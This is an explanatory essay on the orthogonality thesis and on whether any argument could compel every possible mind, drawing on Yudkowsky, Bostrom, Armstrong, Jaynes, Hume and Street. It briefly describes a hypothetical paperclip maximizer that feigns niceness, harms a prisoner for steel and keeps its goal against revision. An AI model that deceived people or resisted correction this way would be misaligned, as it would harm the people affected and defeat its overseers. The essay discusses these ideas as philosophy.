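# Whether any reasons for action would compel every possible agent, and what an AI that looked for them would find

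## The question and the terms it needs

Some people expect that a sufficiently intelligent AI would work out for itself what is right, and would then do it. If they are correct, engineers need only make the AI good at reasoning and don't have to build goodness into it. Their opponents hold that an AI does whatever its goals lead it to do, and that discoveries about right and wrong need not change those goals. The dispute affects how much care designers must take over what an AI wants. It depends on an old philosophical question about whether any reason for action holds for every possible agent, and whether every agent that understood such a reason would act on it.

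The hope is much older than computers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) recounts how the philosopher J. L. Mackie found a version of it in Plato's *Republic*, where philosophers rule. On Mackie's reading, Plato thinks people can safely trust these rulers with unchecked power because their education has acquainted them with the Form of the Good, and anyone who knows the Good pursues it, whatever their other inclinations. The modern idea is close to this, with a machine in the philosopher-king's place.

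Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, attacked that idea in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008), where he distinguished two forms of it. Some people already have a moral principle and believe that any AI must arrive at it, so no programmer has to write it in. Others think they are too flawed to teach an AI anything about virtue, and hope that a machine free of human constraints will find virtue on its own, perhaps a kind that no human has imagined. Yudkowsky has more sympathy for the second group's motive but thinks both groups are mistaken.

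### Agents, goals and paperclips

In this report, an agent is any system that chooses actions based on their expected results. This includes a person, as well as a chess program that chooses moves by evaluating the positions they are likely to lead to.

A man cooking dinner for friends wants them to enjoy the evening. He wants this for its own sake, which makes it a final goal. He also wants to reach the fishmonger before closing time, but only for the sake of the dinner, and he would drop the errand if a guest offered to bring the food. The errand is a means, which philosophers call an instrumental goal.

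A utility function assigns each possible outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose the trip to the fishmonger has an 80% chance of ending in a splendid meal, which the host scores at 10, and a 20% chance of ending at a locked door and toast for dinner, which he scores at 2. Pasta from the cupboard is a certain 7. Weighting each score by its probability gives the trip an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, which is more than 7, so he goes. In general, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over all outcomes *o*, of P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), where P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of the outcome given the action and U(*o*) is its score. An agent with a utility function picks the action with the highest expected utility.

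Suppose a second host dreads embarrassment and scores the toast at −10. For him the fish comes to 6, so he boils the pasta. The two hosts agree on every fact, including the odds that the shop has closed, and do the arithmetic equally well. They differ only in their scores. Real people's preferences seldom fit a single list of numbers, but scoring outcomes this way separates an agent's beliefs about what leads to what from its ranking of the possible outcomes.

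In this debate, "intelligence" usually means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", as Bostrom (2012) defines it in *The Superintelligent Will*. The definition is deliberately narrow. Some philosophers use "rational" in a richer sense, on which an agent with absurd ends is not fully rational, however skilfully it pursues them. If "intelligent" had that richer sense, an intelligent AI would have reasonable goals by definition, and we would learn nothing about what a powerful machine might do.

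The standard test case is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined, highly capable agent whose only final goal is that there be more paperclips, so its utility function simply counts them. *Orthogonality Thesis*, by Yudkowsky, introduces it by supposing that aliens offer to pay us a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would then have to work out how many paperclips a given plan would produce and how to find a plan that produces many, and neither problem is mysterious. The paperclip maximizer works on the same two problems without being paid, because it wants paperclips. It might do scientific research or pretend to be nice for a while if it expected more paperclips to result. Bostrom's other examples are an AI that counts the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and one that calculates the digits of pi forever. Such dull goals are useful because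 readers can easily credit an AI that pursues knowledge or happiness with human feelings about those things, and they are less tempted to do so when the goal is paperclips.

### Three questions about one act

A prison guard knows that it would be cruel to take away a prisoner's blanket on a freezing night. He could describe how the cold will feel, how long it will last and why most people would be appalled. He takes the blanket anyway because the shivering amuses him, and he sleeps well afterwards.

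Suppose it is true that the guard acts wrongly. Moral realists would add that this is true regardless of what the guard or anyone else thinks or wants.

Whether the guard has a reason to leave the blanket alone is a separate matter. The reason at issue is a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favour of an action whether or not it moves anyone. The wording goes back to the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). Normative reasons can conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone present is a reason to keep quiet. What one ought to do depends on which reason is stronger. So the cruelty of the act could count against it even if something else counted for it.

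A motivating reason is a consideration that actually moves a given agent to act. The guard's motivating reason is that the shivering amuses him, and the cruelty doesn't move him at all.

The answer to the first question, then, is yes, the answer to the third is no, and philosophers disagree about the second. Bernard Williams, in *Internal and external reasons*, starts from an ambiguity in sentences of the form "A has a reason to do this". On one reading, the sentence is true only if the action would serve some motive A has, while on the other it can be true whatever A's motives are. Williams accepts only reasons of the first kind, which he calls internal. Suppose the guard has no sympathy, wish to be decent, fear of exposure or any other motive from which sound reasoning would lead him to leave the blanket. Williams would then say that he has no reason to leave it, though the rest of us may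 still call him cruel. Immanuel Kant took the opposite view. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises him, he held that knowing that something is the right thing to do supplies a reason without any help from desire.

The answers to the three questions can differ in other combinations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. That the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a normative reason for it and the reason that moves her. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, and then what moves her is no reason for her, as minister, to introduce it. Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona because, as he supposes, she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so the consideration that moves him doesn't count in favour of anything. The fact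 that he *believes* she was unfaithful explains the killing, and philosophers call this an explanatory reason. "Because of how its designers trained it" would be an explanatory reason for something an AI did, and would leave open both what moved the AI and whether anything favoured the act. A person can even treat the first two questions as separate. She might judge that it would be right to keep a promise without judging that she has any reason to keep it, perhaps because she thinks, mistakenly or not, that truths about rightness don't settle what one has reason to do.

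An amoralist is a person who sincerely judges an act wrong and remains wholly unmoved by that judgment. Philosophers dispute whether anyone could be one. Bromwich (2013) notes that those who think amoralists are possible cite everyday examples, including psychopaths and people with depression. Their opponents say that the supposed amoralist either doesn't grasp what "wrong" means or uses the word only to report what other people call wrong. We don't need to settle this dispute for now, because the example of the guard requires only that he understand what he is doing to the prisoner. The paperclip maximizer would be like the guard but without the malice. It would take the prisoner's bed for the steel in the frame, and it could predict as well as any human how the prisoner would spend the night and what people would say about what it had done.

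A consideration is compelling for an agent if, once the agent understands it, the agent accepts it and acts on it. The prisoner's suffering is compelling for most people but not for this guard, so we have to say which agent a consideration is compelling for. A universally compelling argument would be one that every possible mind would accept once it understood the argument. "Every possible mind" includes any mind that someone could build or that could arise in some other way, and human minds are a small part of that range.

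An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, sets out the hope in six steps: (1) there are true facts about morality; (2) intelligence tends to bring true beliefs; (3) it therefore tends to bring true moral beliefs; (4) moral beliefs constrain final goals; (5) so a superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, will probably have final goals that fit its mostly true moral beliefs; and (6) it will probably be moral. The first three steps concern truth, and the fourth moves to action by treating the belief that something is wrong as "a very good reason and motivator" for not doing it. That phrase answers the second and third questions together. A footnote grants that a reader who sees no general connection between moral belief and motivation can stop at the fourth step.

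*Can AI do philosophy?*, from the research organisation Forethought, puts the odds at maybe 60% that it is possible, at least in principle, to create AIs able to answer important moral questions correctly. Someone could accept that figure, or a much higher one, and still have no view on whether such an AI would act on its answers. To conclude that it would, without any further assumption about how the AI works inside, one needs the claim that whatever is right must motivate every agent that understands it. Yudkowsky found no standard name for this position and calls it universalist moral internalism.

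### The argument against the hope

The argument on the other side has four steps.

1. The force that someone feels in a moral consideration depends on the mind that feels it. To treat the force as a feature of the consideration itself is to commit what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy, taking a feature of one's own mind for a feature of the world.
2. Possible minds can differ without limit, in how they respond to considerations as in everything else.
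3. So no consideration moves every possible mind.
4. So an AI that searched for a reason binding on every possible agent would find nothing it could use. It would find either no such reason or an unlimited supply of arbitrary ones, with nothing to choose between them.

Most of the material comes from *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, where Yudkowsky sums up the first step by saying that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them. The first three steps are about what moves agents, which was the third question about the guard, and they are compatible with the guard having acted wrongly. The fourth step is about reasons that *bind*, which can mean two things. If a binding reason is one that would move every agent, step 4 follows closely from step 3. If it is a normative reason that holds for every agent whether or not the agent cares, step 4 makes a further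 claim. It then moves from the third question to the second, while the six-step argument moves from the second to the third.

The word "every" also matters, because step 3 would be true if a single possible mind stayed unmoved by each consideration, even if nobody ever built that mind. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might compel any neurologically intact human, but he regards that as very different from compelling all minds. The six-step essay concludes only that superintelligent agents are *likely* to be moral, and its author concedes that the argument does not challenge the modest claim that some possible design is a paperclip maximizer. Both conclusions could be true, and neither settles what an engineer would most like to know, which is how the AIs that people actually build will respond to moral considerations when they understand them.

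Yudkowsky and Bostrom defend the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky warns on this basis that an AI whose makers fail to make it nice will not decide to be nice on its own. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants, but they disagree about whether knowing such a truth must motivate an agent to act on it. Kantians try to find moral requirements in reason itself, so that an agent could not escape them by wanting something else.

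The last party expects agents to come to share goals because the conditions they live under select for goals that work in a group, not because an argument persuades them. A commenter on the six-step essay similarly describes human morality as "what being a social species feels like from the inside". The commenter writes that groups fall apart when their members treat each other badly enough, and that lions or naked mole rats with our intelligence would have a different morality from ours. An AI would be a species of its own, and the commenter asks whether it will be social and whether it will count us as part of its group.

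## Why an argument's force looks like a property of the argument

The argument against the hope that some reasons would compel every possible agent begins with the mind projection fallacy, which Jaynes noticed in his colleagues' thinking about probability. Suppose you flip a coin, slap it against your wrist and don't look. The coin already shows heads or tails, but you would rightly give heads a 50% probability. *Mind projection fallacy*, a glossary entry on the online forum LessWrong, uses this case to show why it is a mistake to call the coin itself uncertain. The 50% measures your ignorance, so a friend who peeks can be certain while you are still at 50%, even though the coin is the same for both of you.

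Jaynes (1989), in *Clearing Up Mysteries*, compared the error to a film projector, which makes marks on a tiny strip of film look like objects moving across a large screen. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, divided it into two forms. In one, people mistake something they imagined for a real property of nature, as when they believed a god controlled the weather. In the other, they mistake their own ignorance for indecision in nature, so that "I can't tell what will happen" becomes "nothing determines what will happen". Jaynes complained that statisticians talk about randomness as if it were a property like mass or length. He thought no statistical test could detect it, just as no test could detect ugliness. A hundred computer programs could each set the times of events by a complicated rule and still produce the frequencies we expect of random events. An experimenter who didn't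 know the rule would almost certainly never find it by collecting more data, and might conclude that there was no rule.

He also had a mathematical reason for denying that probabilities are physical influences. Suppose a particle counter clicks at a steady average rate and records 10 clicks in an hour. Each click had a 3/4 chance of coming after the first fifteen minutes, so the chance that those minutes were silent is (3/4)^10, or about 6%. The total for the hour changes what we should believe about the first fifteen minutes, but it can't have affected them, because they came earlier. The probability therefore depends on what we can infer, which can differ from what causes what.

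Gamblers seldom notice any of this, and American Scientist's *Honesty in Inference* suggests why. Most of what a person can learn about the world makes almost no difference to the odds on a coin. The odds are the same whether the moon is new or full, so they look as if they belong to the coin. Weight misled people in a similar way. It depends on the planet as well as the object, and a sack of flour would weigh about a sixth as much on the Moon, but everyone who had lifted a sack had done so on Earth.

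David Hume made a related claim about beauty and morality more than two centuries earlier, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his 1751 book on morals. He says that reason discovers objects as they are, while taste adds something, "gilding or staining all natural objects with the colours, borrowed from internal sentiment". Euclid explained every quality of the circle but didn't mention its beauty, because the beauty is an effect that the figure has on a certain kind of mind. Hume thinks crimes are similar. Oedipus didn't know that the man he killed was his father. Nero knew whom he was killing when he had his mother Agrippina put to death, and we detest him because we have feelings that he had hardened himself against. Like the prison guard with the blanket, Nero wasn't missing a fact that an argument could have supplied.

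Euclid's silence is weaker evidence than Hume makes it, because Euclid also says nothing about the mass of a hoop, and hoops have mass. Hume thinks human nature is such that we can't help feeling disapproval when we see treachery, whereas Jaynes describes a blunder that careful people avoid. Hume traces the standard of taste to "the internal frame and constitution of animals", and animals with another constitution might have another standard.

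### The missing slot

A predicate is what remains of a sentence when you take out the names. "… is tall" has one slot to fill, and "… is taller than …" has two, so logicians call them one-place and two-place predicates. Yudkowsky's essay *2-Place and 1-Place Words* (2008) uses this distinction to explain a picture common on old pulp magazine covers, in which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The essay imagines the artist, Fred, arguing that the alien isn't stupid and can see that the woman has soft skin instead of slimy scales, so it naturally prefers her to its own kind.

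Fred treats attractiveness as having a single slot, for the person admired. It has another, for the admirer. He is like someone who asks whether a house stands on the left or the right side of the road without saying which way the car is going. With both slots showing, the essay's invented scores are easy to read:

- Attractiveness(Fred, woman) = 5
- Attractiveness(alien, woman) = 0.01
- Attractiveness(alien, slime mould) = 3

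Programmers sometimes fill one slot of a function and leave the other open, which they call currying. If you give "plus" only the number 2, you get a new function that adds 2 to any number. Likewise, filling the admirer's slot with Fred gives a function that depends only on the woman. Someone could define this function in terms of curves, skin texture and clothing without mentioning Fred. Her score of 5 is then a fact about her, and the alien could calculate it as well as anyone. Fred's mistake is to expect the alien to choose by that function when the alien uses a different one.

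Another of Yudkowsky's essays, on the site Read the Sequences, suggests why the mistake is so easy to make. Fred's brain seems to store the woman's attractiveness the way it stores her height and weight, without recording who is looking, so his response to her feels to him like one of her features.

"Compelling" works the same way, which is why the guard and most other people could differ over the prisoner's suffering. Compels(argument, mind) means that an argument is compelling for a given mind. When you consider an argument yourself, the second slot always holds your own mind, so you have no occasion to notice it. Compels(argument, me) then feels like Compelling(argument), a property of the argument alone.

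The remark that no intelligent agent would want mere paperclips relies on a human ordering of outcomes from worse to better, which philosophers call an axiology. The word "mere" places paperclips low in that ordering. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* makes this diagnosis of people who call the paperclip maximizer's goal too dumb for anything intelligent to choose. Their own brains do the ranking, but they expect any clever agent to reproduce it, as though it would have to be stupid to miss how little paperclips matter. With the slot restored, the remark means that paperclips matter little by human standards, which is true and which the paperclip maximizer could know.

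We can legitimately fill the second slot with "every possible mind". "Compels every possible mind" has one slot left, for the argument, so it would be a real property of an argument if any argument had it. The fallacy is to infer "compels every possible mind" from "compels me", having checked only one mind.

### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's story *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) imagines a species that makes this mistake. Its people care most about building correct heaps of pebbles and scattering incorrect ones, though they can't say what makes a heap correct. Their early heaps held 23 or 29 pebbles. Three thousand years ago the Great Leader Biko proclaimed a heap of 91 correct, and his followers built many more. Over the centuries educated opinion turned against 91, and people scattered all the heaps of that size. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957.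 The war ended when a philosopher set a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19, which even the losing side found persuasive.

The story never mentions prime numbers, but the reader soon sees that a heap is correct when its size is prime. Biko's 91 is 7 × 13, and 1957 is 19 × 103.

The pebble-sorters are about to build artificial intelligence. A group called the Heap Relativists warns that an AI might decide that heaps of 8 are correct. Nearly everyone else finds this absurd, since a mind the size of a planet would see that 8 is wrong, and a mind too stupid to see it would be no threat. They are just as confident that if Biko had built an AI to make as many heaps of 91 as possible, it would eventually become clever enough to notice that its utility function was incorrect and rewrite it to favour 101 or 103. History seems to support them. Better-educated civilisations have come to agree about heaps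 that their ancestors disputed, while the pebble-sorters' nearest animal relatives make only heaps of 2 or 3, and sometimes an incorrect 9, and fish make none.

The pebble-sorters are right that a superintelligent AI would know that 8 isn't prime. One reader objected to the story on these grounds, saying the AI would easily work out what the pebble-sorters were after. Another replied that nobody doubts the AI would know, and that the danger is that it might not care. You can tell a correct heap from an incorrect one too, but that probably doesn't make you want to stack pebbles.

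The historical trend is real too, but everyone in it was a pebble-sorter. The heaps of 103 and 19 could end a war because both sides already wanted heaps with the property that the arithmetic tested. Greater intelligence helped the pebble-sorters get more of what they wanted, so the trend is weak evidence about a mind that wants something else.

Readers also fairly objected that Yudkowsky made pebble-sorting pointless on purpose. His characters offer no reason for preferring primes, whereas people who work seriously on morality try to give reasons. So the story can show how things would feel to a species whose deepest values didn't compel other minds, but not that humans are such a species. Another reader doubted that human morality has a single hidden rule, as pebble-sorting has primeness. If it doesn't, the question of what "compels us" may have no definite answer even when "us" means only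 humans, and there would be no single rule for a designer to find and give to a machine.

### Why human values feel authoritative

In the story, the pebble-sorters may have acquired their passion by accident, through runaway sexual selection. Human values also have an evolutionary history. The LessWrong Wiki describes how natural selection turned pressures on our ancestors into psychological drives, which still operate whether or not anyone thinks about reproduction. When a father gets up at three in the morning for a crying baby, the crying itself seems to require it, and he isn't calculating how many descendants he will have.

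The philosopher Sharon Street used this kind of history to argue against moral realism in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). She thinks our ancestors experienced some things as called for long before they could put a moral judgment into words. Ancestors who felt that a child's hunger called for food tended to leave more descendants than those who felt that it called for nothing. If humans had evolved more like lions, she suggests, men might often have felt that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring. Inheriting responses that take the form of demands would explain why our values seem to come from outside us with authority.

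Street asks realists whether natural selection had anything to do with the truths about value that they believe in. If they say no, evolution shaped our values without regard to what is truly valuable. We would be like people who set out for Bermuda and let the wind and tides steer the boat, and we would arrive only by a remarkable coincidence. If they say yes, they have to claim that our ancestors did better because they grasped truths about value. Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. Feeling that hunger calls for food led our ancestors to feed their children, and this explanation works equally well whether or not the feeling was true. She concludes that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things.

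Realists reply that a belief's causal history doesn't show that the belief is false. A child who learned that 7 × 8 = 56 by chanting it is still right. Street can accept this, because her complaint is that realists have no good explanation of how we came to be right. Some realists try to explain it by arguing that if survival is generally good, selection for attitudes that promote survival would have pushed us towards true beliefs about value, even though none of our ancestors was detecting truths about value. Street objects that they are assuming a judgment about value, that survival is good, when the reliability of such judgments is in dispute. Realists can answer that value judgments aren't the only ones we have to rely on while checking them, since we also use our eyes to check our eyesight.

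Neither side has a decisive argument, but we need only part of Street's to address the question about universal force. If natural selection gave us feelings of demand because they led people to feed their children, we would have those feelings whether or not any consideration moved every possible mind.

### Testing the diagnosis

When a moral consideration moves you, that is some evidence that it would move every possible mind, but much weaker evidence than it feels like. Suppose that before consulting your feelings you gave the consideration a 20% chance of moving every possible mind. If it would, it certainly moves you. If it wouldn't, it may well move you anyway, because you are human and it moves most humans. Say the chance of that is 90%. By Bayes's theorem, learning that it moves you raises the 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9), or about 22%.

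That removes a bad reason for believing in universal force, but it doesn't give us a reason to disbelieve in it. Some features that seem to belong to an object really do, and mass is one of them. Fred sees both the woman's height and her attractiveness as properties of her, and he is right about the height. If he and the alien both weigh her on a balance, they will find the same mass, even if they disagree about her looks. Since a feature can seem to belong to an object whether or not it does, we have to compare observers to find out which features do.

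The same caution applies to Jaynes's favourite example. Many physicists believe that some quantum events have no deeper cause. If they are right, a student who reasons "I can't predict this, so nothing determines it" has argued badly for a true conclusion. Jaynes objected that an experiment can show only that nobody found a cause, not that none exists. Someone who fails to find a universally compelling reason and concludes that there isn't one is open to a similar objection.

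Calling a belief a projection can presuppose that it is false. *Mind Projection* (2018), a chapter in a handbook of bad arguments, defines the fallacy as reasoning that the world has features which we wrongly project on to it. On that definition, we can't accuse believers in universal force of projecting until we have shown on other grounds that they are wrong.

*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that some possible minds would go on believing in a young Earth whatever evidence they saw, but their belief wouldn't make the Earth any younger. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about the paperclip maximizer. It never considers whether making paperclips is justified, so its behaviour can't show that its goal is as well justified as ours.

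Some argument might compel every possible mind, even though Compels has two slots, one for an argument and one for a mind. "Divides" also has two slots, and while 3 divides only some whole numbers, 1 divides all of them. To rule out a universally compelling argument, one would have to show that for every argument, some possible mind could understand it and remain unmoved.

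## The case that some possible mind rejects any given argument

Even if some possible mind rejects each argument, it need not be the same mind each time. In logical notation, "for every argument A, some mind m rejects it" is ∀A ∃m (m rejects A). Swapping the quantifiers gives ∃m ∀A (m rejects A), which means that one particular mind rejects every argument. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, just as "someone is everyone's mother" doesn't follow from "everyone has a mother". A mind that rejected every argument couldn't make even simple inferences, such as concluding from a road sign that a bridge was closed.

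Yudkowsky and others who deny that any argument is universally compelling need only the weaker claim that, for each argument, some possible mind rejects it. It can be a different mind for each argument. They have defended this claim by appealing to the number of possible minds, by describing how a mind could be altered to reject a given argument, and by pointing to formulas for capable agents that work with almost any goal.

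### Counting minds

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), Yudkowsky considers all the minds that someone could specify in a trillion bits or less. There are 2 to the power of a trillion possible strings of exactly a trillion bits, a number with about 300 billion digits. The claim that every mind in this set accepts a given argument has about that many chances to be false, so we should expect an exception somewhere. The claim that at least one mind accepts it has as many chances to be true, so we should expect even a terrible argument to convince some mind.

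This would be almost conclusive if each mind's response to an argument were independent of the others'. Suppose each mind had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of rejecting a certain argument. The expected number of dissenters would still have about 300 billion digits, and the chance that there were none would be negligible.

But a single fact can make a claim true in every case, however many cases there are. If you multiply any whole number by the next one up, the answer is even. Among the first 2-to-the-trillionth whole numbers, this claim has as many chances to fail as Yudkowsky's claims about minds, and it never does, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Other claims hold by definition. Every mind on Yudkowsky's list takes a trillion bits or less to specify, because the list includes only such minds. If something about being a mind guaranteed assent to a certain argument,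 the number of minds would make no difference.

Someone in a 2013 LessWrong discussion made a similar objection using prime numbers. Nearly all primes are odd, so if you know only that a number is prime, you should bet that it is odd. But it would be silly to use this against someone who says that 2 is an even prime, since she didn't pick 2 at random and can show you that it is even. Kant's followers didn't pick their moral argument at random either. They have a reason for thinking that every agent is committed to it, and we have to examine that reason to find out whether it is any good. Counting possible minds can make us sceptical of a universal claim before we examine the reason for it, but it can't replace examining it.

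There are also fewer minds than strings of bits, since most strings would do nothing intelligible if run. One reader of *No Universally Compelling Arguments* recalled that leading AI researchers once thought systems built from symbolic logic were the most promising place to look for artificial minds. The reader believed no such system would be a mind, and suspected that minds are very rare in the space we imagine for them.

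Yudkowsky later called the counting argument "exceptionally generic" because it applies equally well to any property a mind might have, though he still gives it weight. *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, contains a more cautious version. A designer with a billion yes-or-no choices could produce 2 to the power of a billion different minds. Even if most of them share a property we dislike, we may be able to find an unusual design that lacks it. The argument is most useful against the habit of thinking of AIs as a foreign tribe whose customs we could ask about. Yudkowsky suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia, which both get energy from nearly the same rotating molecular machine.

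### The little grey man

In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky also argues by describing how to build a mind that disagrees. Suppose a computer considers an argument and signals agreement when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts at time T. An engineer could build an almost identical computer with a trapdoor under that transistor. At time T, a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, so this computer disagrees. (In a real machine, a few extra components could do his job.) The same method works for any argument, because for any physical system that responds to an input in one way, there could be another that responds differently. Yudkowsky says that someone who insists a good enough argument must still win is imagining a little blue woman who appears from nowhere and strangles the grey man, though nobody built her into the machine.

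Yudkowsky argues that an AI is not separate from its program. He writes, "The code is not given to the AI; the code is the AI." We may be tempted to believe in the blue woman because we imagine a separate mind, which he calls the ghost in the machine. A ghost could treat its program as a servant treats written orders, and refuse any it found unreasonable. A good enough argument could then appeal to the ghost's own good sense, whatever the program said. An engineer can write an AI that reviews its own code and objects to parts of it, but the AI does this by running more code, with whatever standards the engineer or its training gave it. Yudkowsky also thinks that if we tried to reach pure reason by removing all of a mind's assumptions, we would end up with a rock.

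One reader replied that an AI could correct our ethics without any ghost in the machine. It might run code that other code had written in response to the world, and no human could trace that code back to what a programmer typed. This is possible, and the AI's conclusions might be excellent. But they would still depend on how the AI learned, and a machine that learned differently could reach different conclusions.

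However, the grey man guarantees only a different output. Suppose the argument is that a bridge is unsafe because its cables have rusted through and bridges with rusted cables fall down. If the grey man changes only the answer on the screen, the computer may have accepted the argument without being able to report it. Another reader imagined a copy of his own mind attached to a device that resets the copy whenever someone asks whether the sky is blue. He would call the copy a mind and say the device is outside it.

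If the grey man changes the belief itself, the computer will believe that the cables have rusted through, that such bridges fall down, and that this one is safe, so it will judge bridges poorly. Someone may also put the same argument to it later in other words. To recognise the argument in every wording, the grey man would need to understand it about as well as the computer does.

We can produce a dissenter for every argument by tampering with a mind, but that dissenter may only be prevented from expressing agreement, or may reason badly. People who believe that some arguments have universal force can accept this. One reader doubted whether anyone had ever thought that an argument could convince every mind, given how often we meet irrational people. This reader suggested that the serious claim is that some arguments would compel any *sufficiently rational* mind. To answer that claim, we need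 a dissenter that reasons well.

### Leaving the goal blank

The formula for expected utility multiplies each outcome's probability, P, by its score, U, and it works with any utility function. An agent can learn something about the world from an argument and so change its probabilities, but nothing in the formula turns a change in P into a change in U.

Suppose the paperclip maximizer is considering taking the prisoner's bed, whose frame contains enough steel for 20,000 paperclips. You explain how badly the prisoner will suffer on the floor, and your evidence raises its estimate of the chance of serious suffering from 60% to 99%. Its utility function counts only paperclips, so taking the bed still scores 20,000 and leaving it scores 0. You then mention that the public would be furious, and it estimates a 10% chance that they would close a factory that would have made a million paperclips.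 Taking the bed would now gain it 20,000 paperclips but lose it 100,000 on average, so it leaves the bed alone. It understood both points, but only the one about the public changed its decision.

Unlike the computer with the grey man, the paperclip maximizer can reject a moral argument without contradicting itself or hiding its agreement. It is unmoved by every moral argument that has no bearing on paperclips, so for those arguments we can make the stronger claim that a single mind rejects them all, without needing a different mind for each.

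There are formulas of this kind for extremely capable agents. AIXI, an ideal agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, points out that we could tie the reward to any goal whose achievement we can measure. No computer could run AIXI, and its computable approximations need enormous resources. Yudkowsky adds that this kind of design suits some goals better than others. The agent's reward has to depend on what it senses, so it would be hard to make it care about how many diamonds there are in the world. But a different design might suit that goal, and Yudkowsky claims only that each goal has some design that suits it.

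The general claim is the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at right angles, like those of a graph, and a point's position on one doesn't limit its position on the other. Bostrom means that nearly all combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, though he doesn't claim that they would be easy to build. He allows for exceptions, such as a very simple system without enough memory to hold a complicated goal.

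The thesis fits with Hume's view that beliefs can motivate people only in combination with a desire, but Bostrom doesn't rely on that view. Even if some moral beliefs are enough to motivate people, a highly intelligent agent might never form those beliefs, or it might have a desire strong enough to override them.

Yudkowsky separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. According to the weak form, for any goal that an agent could work out how to pursue, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that this agent needn't be twisted, inefficient or blind to facts about itself. An agent that wanted paperclips could then be as capable as a superintelligence that aliens paid to make them. The strong form would be false if the agent that wanted paperclips had to be too dim to notice how pointless they are, while the paid superintelligence did not.

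*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses the same two labels for a different distinction. There, the strong thesis is that intelligence and goals can be combined freely in every environment, and the weak thesis is that each combination can exist in some environment. Its counterexamples depend on the agent's surroundings, so they affect only the strong thesis. We need only the weak thesis here, because a mind that could exist in only one strange environment is still a possible mind.

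Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can hardly function if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down. Armstrong's restricted version is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

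He then has to get from AIXI to something that could run on a real machine. He imagines an agent like AIXI using its unlimited resources to design the best practical AI for achieving its goal. If it succeeds, the practical AI could exist, even though its designer couldn't. The argument depends heavily on the designer succeeding, and someone who thinks that no efficient AI could want paperclips will expect it to fail. But this person also has to accept some odd consequences, for example that a whole society would fail to build an efficient paperclip maximizer even if it badly wanted one and had a million years and vast resources.

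Armstrong's argument about oracles is harder to reject. An oracle here is a superintelligent AI that answers questions accurately. Suppose we connect one to a human-level AI whose goal is to make paperclips. The weaker AI asks the oracle how many paperclips each of its plans would produce and picks the plan that would produce the most, so the pair behaves like a superintelligent paperclip maximizer. Any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of its own plans, so if the pair is impossible, this ability must somehow be limited to agents with the right goals. An oracle that refused to help would have goals of its own, so anyone who thinks an oracle wise enough to be useful would refuse must explain why nobody could build a good predictor without such goals.

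Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for AIs that humans could build. In an earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, he says the paper will have succeeded if people who expect a clever AI to work out the right morality have to argue for this instead of assuming it.

Some critics deny that we can separate an agent's intelligence from its goals so neatly. Bennett, in *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, points out that AIXI can perform arbitrarily well or badly depending on the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealised computer that interprets its programs. Bennett concludes that intelligence is tied to embodiment and that the orthogonality thesis is false. The result weakens the claim that AIXI is the best possible agent for any goal. But refuting Armstrong's restricted thesis would require finding a manageable goal that no intelligent agent could have,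 whatever its embodiment, and Bennett's result doesn't identify one.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that scenarios completely separating intelligence from values are highly unrealistic. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence comes with values built in. This may hold for evolved minds, but it doesn't rule out a mind with some other origin that rejects a given argument. One such mind would be enough to stop that argument from being universally compelling.

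### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximizer would not use its intelligence to give itself a better goal, even if it could rewrite its own code. He gives the example of Gandhi being offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does and doesn't want anyone murdered, so he refuses it. Telling him that he would be glad to kill after taking it wouldn't change his mind, because he has to decide with the values he has now. An agent is reflectively stable if its goals survive its own reflection in this way.

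By the same reasoning, an agent would keep a goal that we find worthless. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes a paperclip maximizer that considers switching its goal to the preservation of ecosystems. Its goal while deciding is still to make paperclips, so it asks which choice would lead to more of them. If it expects to make a billion paperclips by keeping its goal and a million by switching, it keeps its goal. The argument that ecosystems matter more could persuade it to switch only if it already cared about something besides paperclips.

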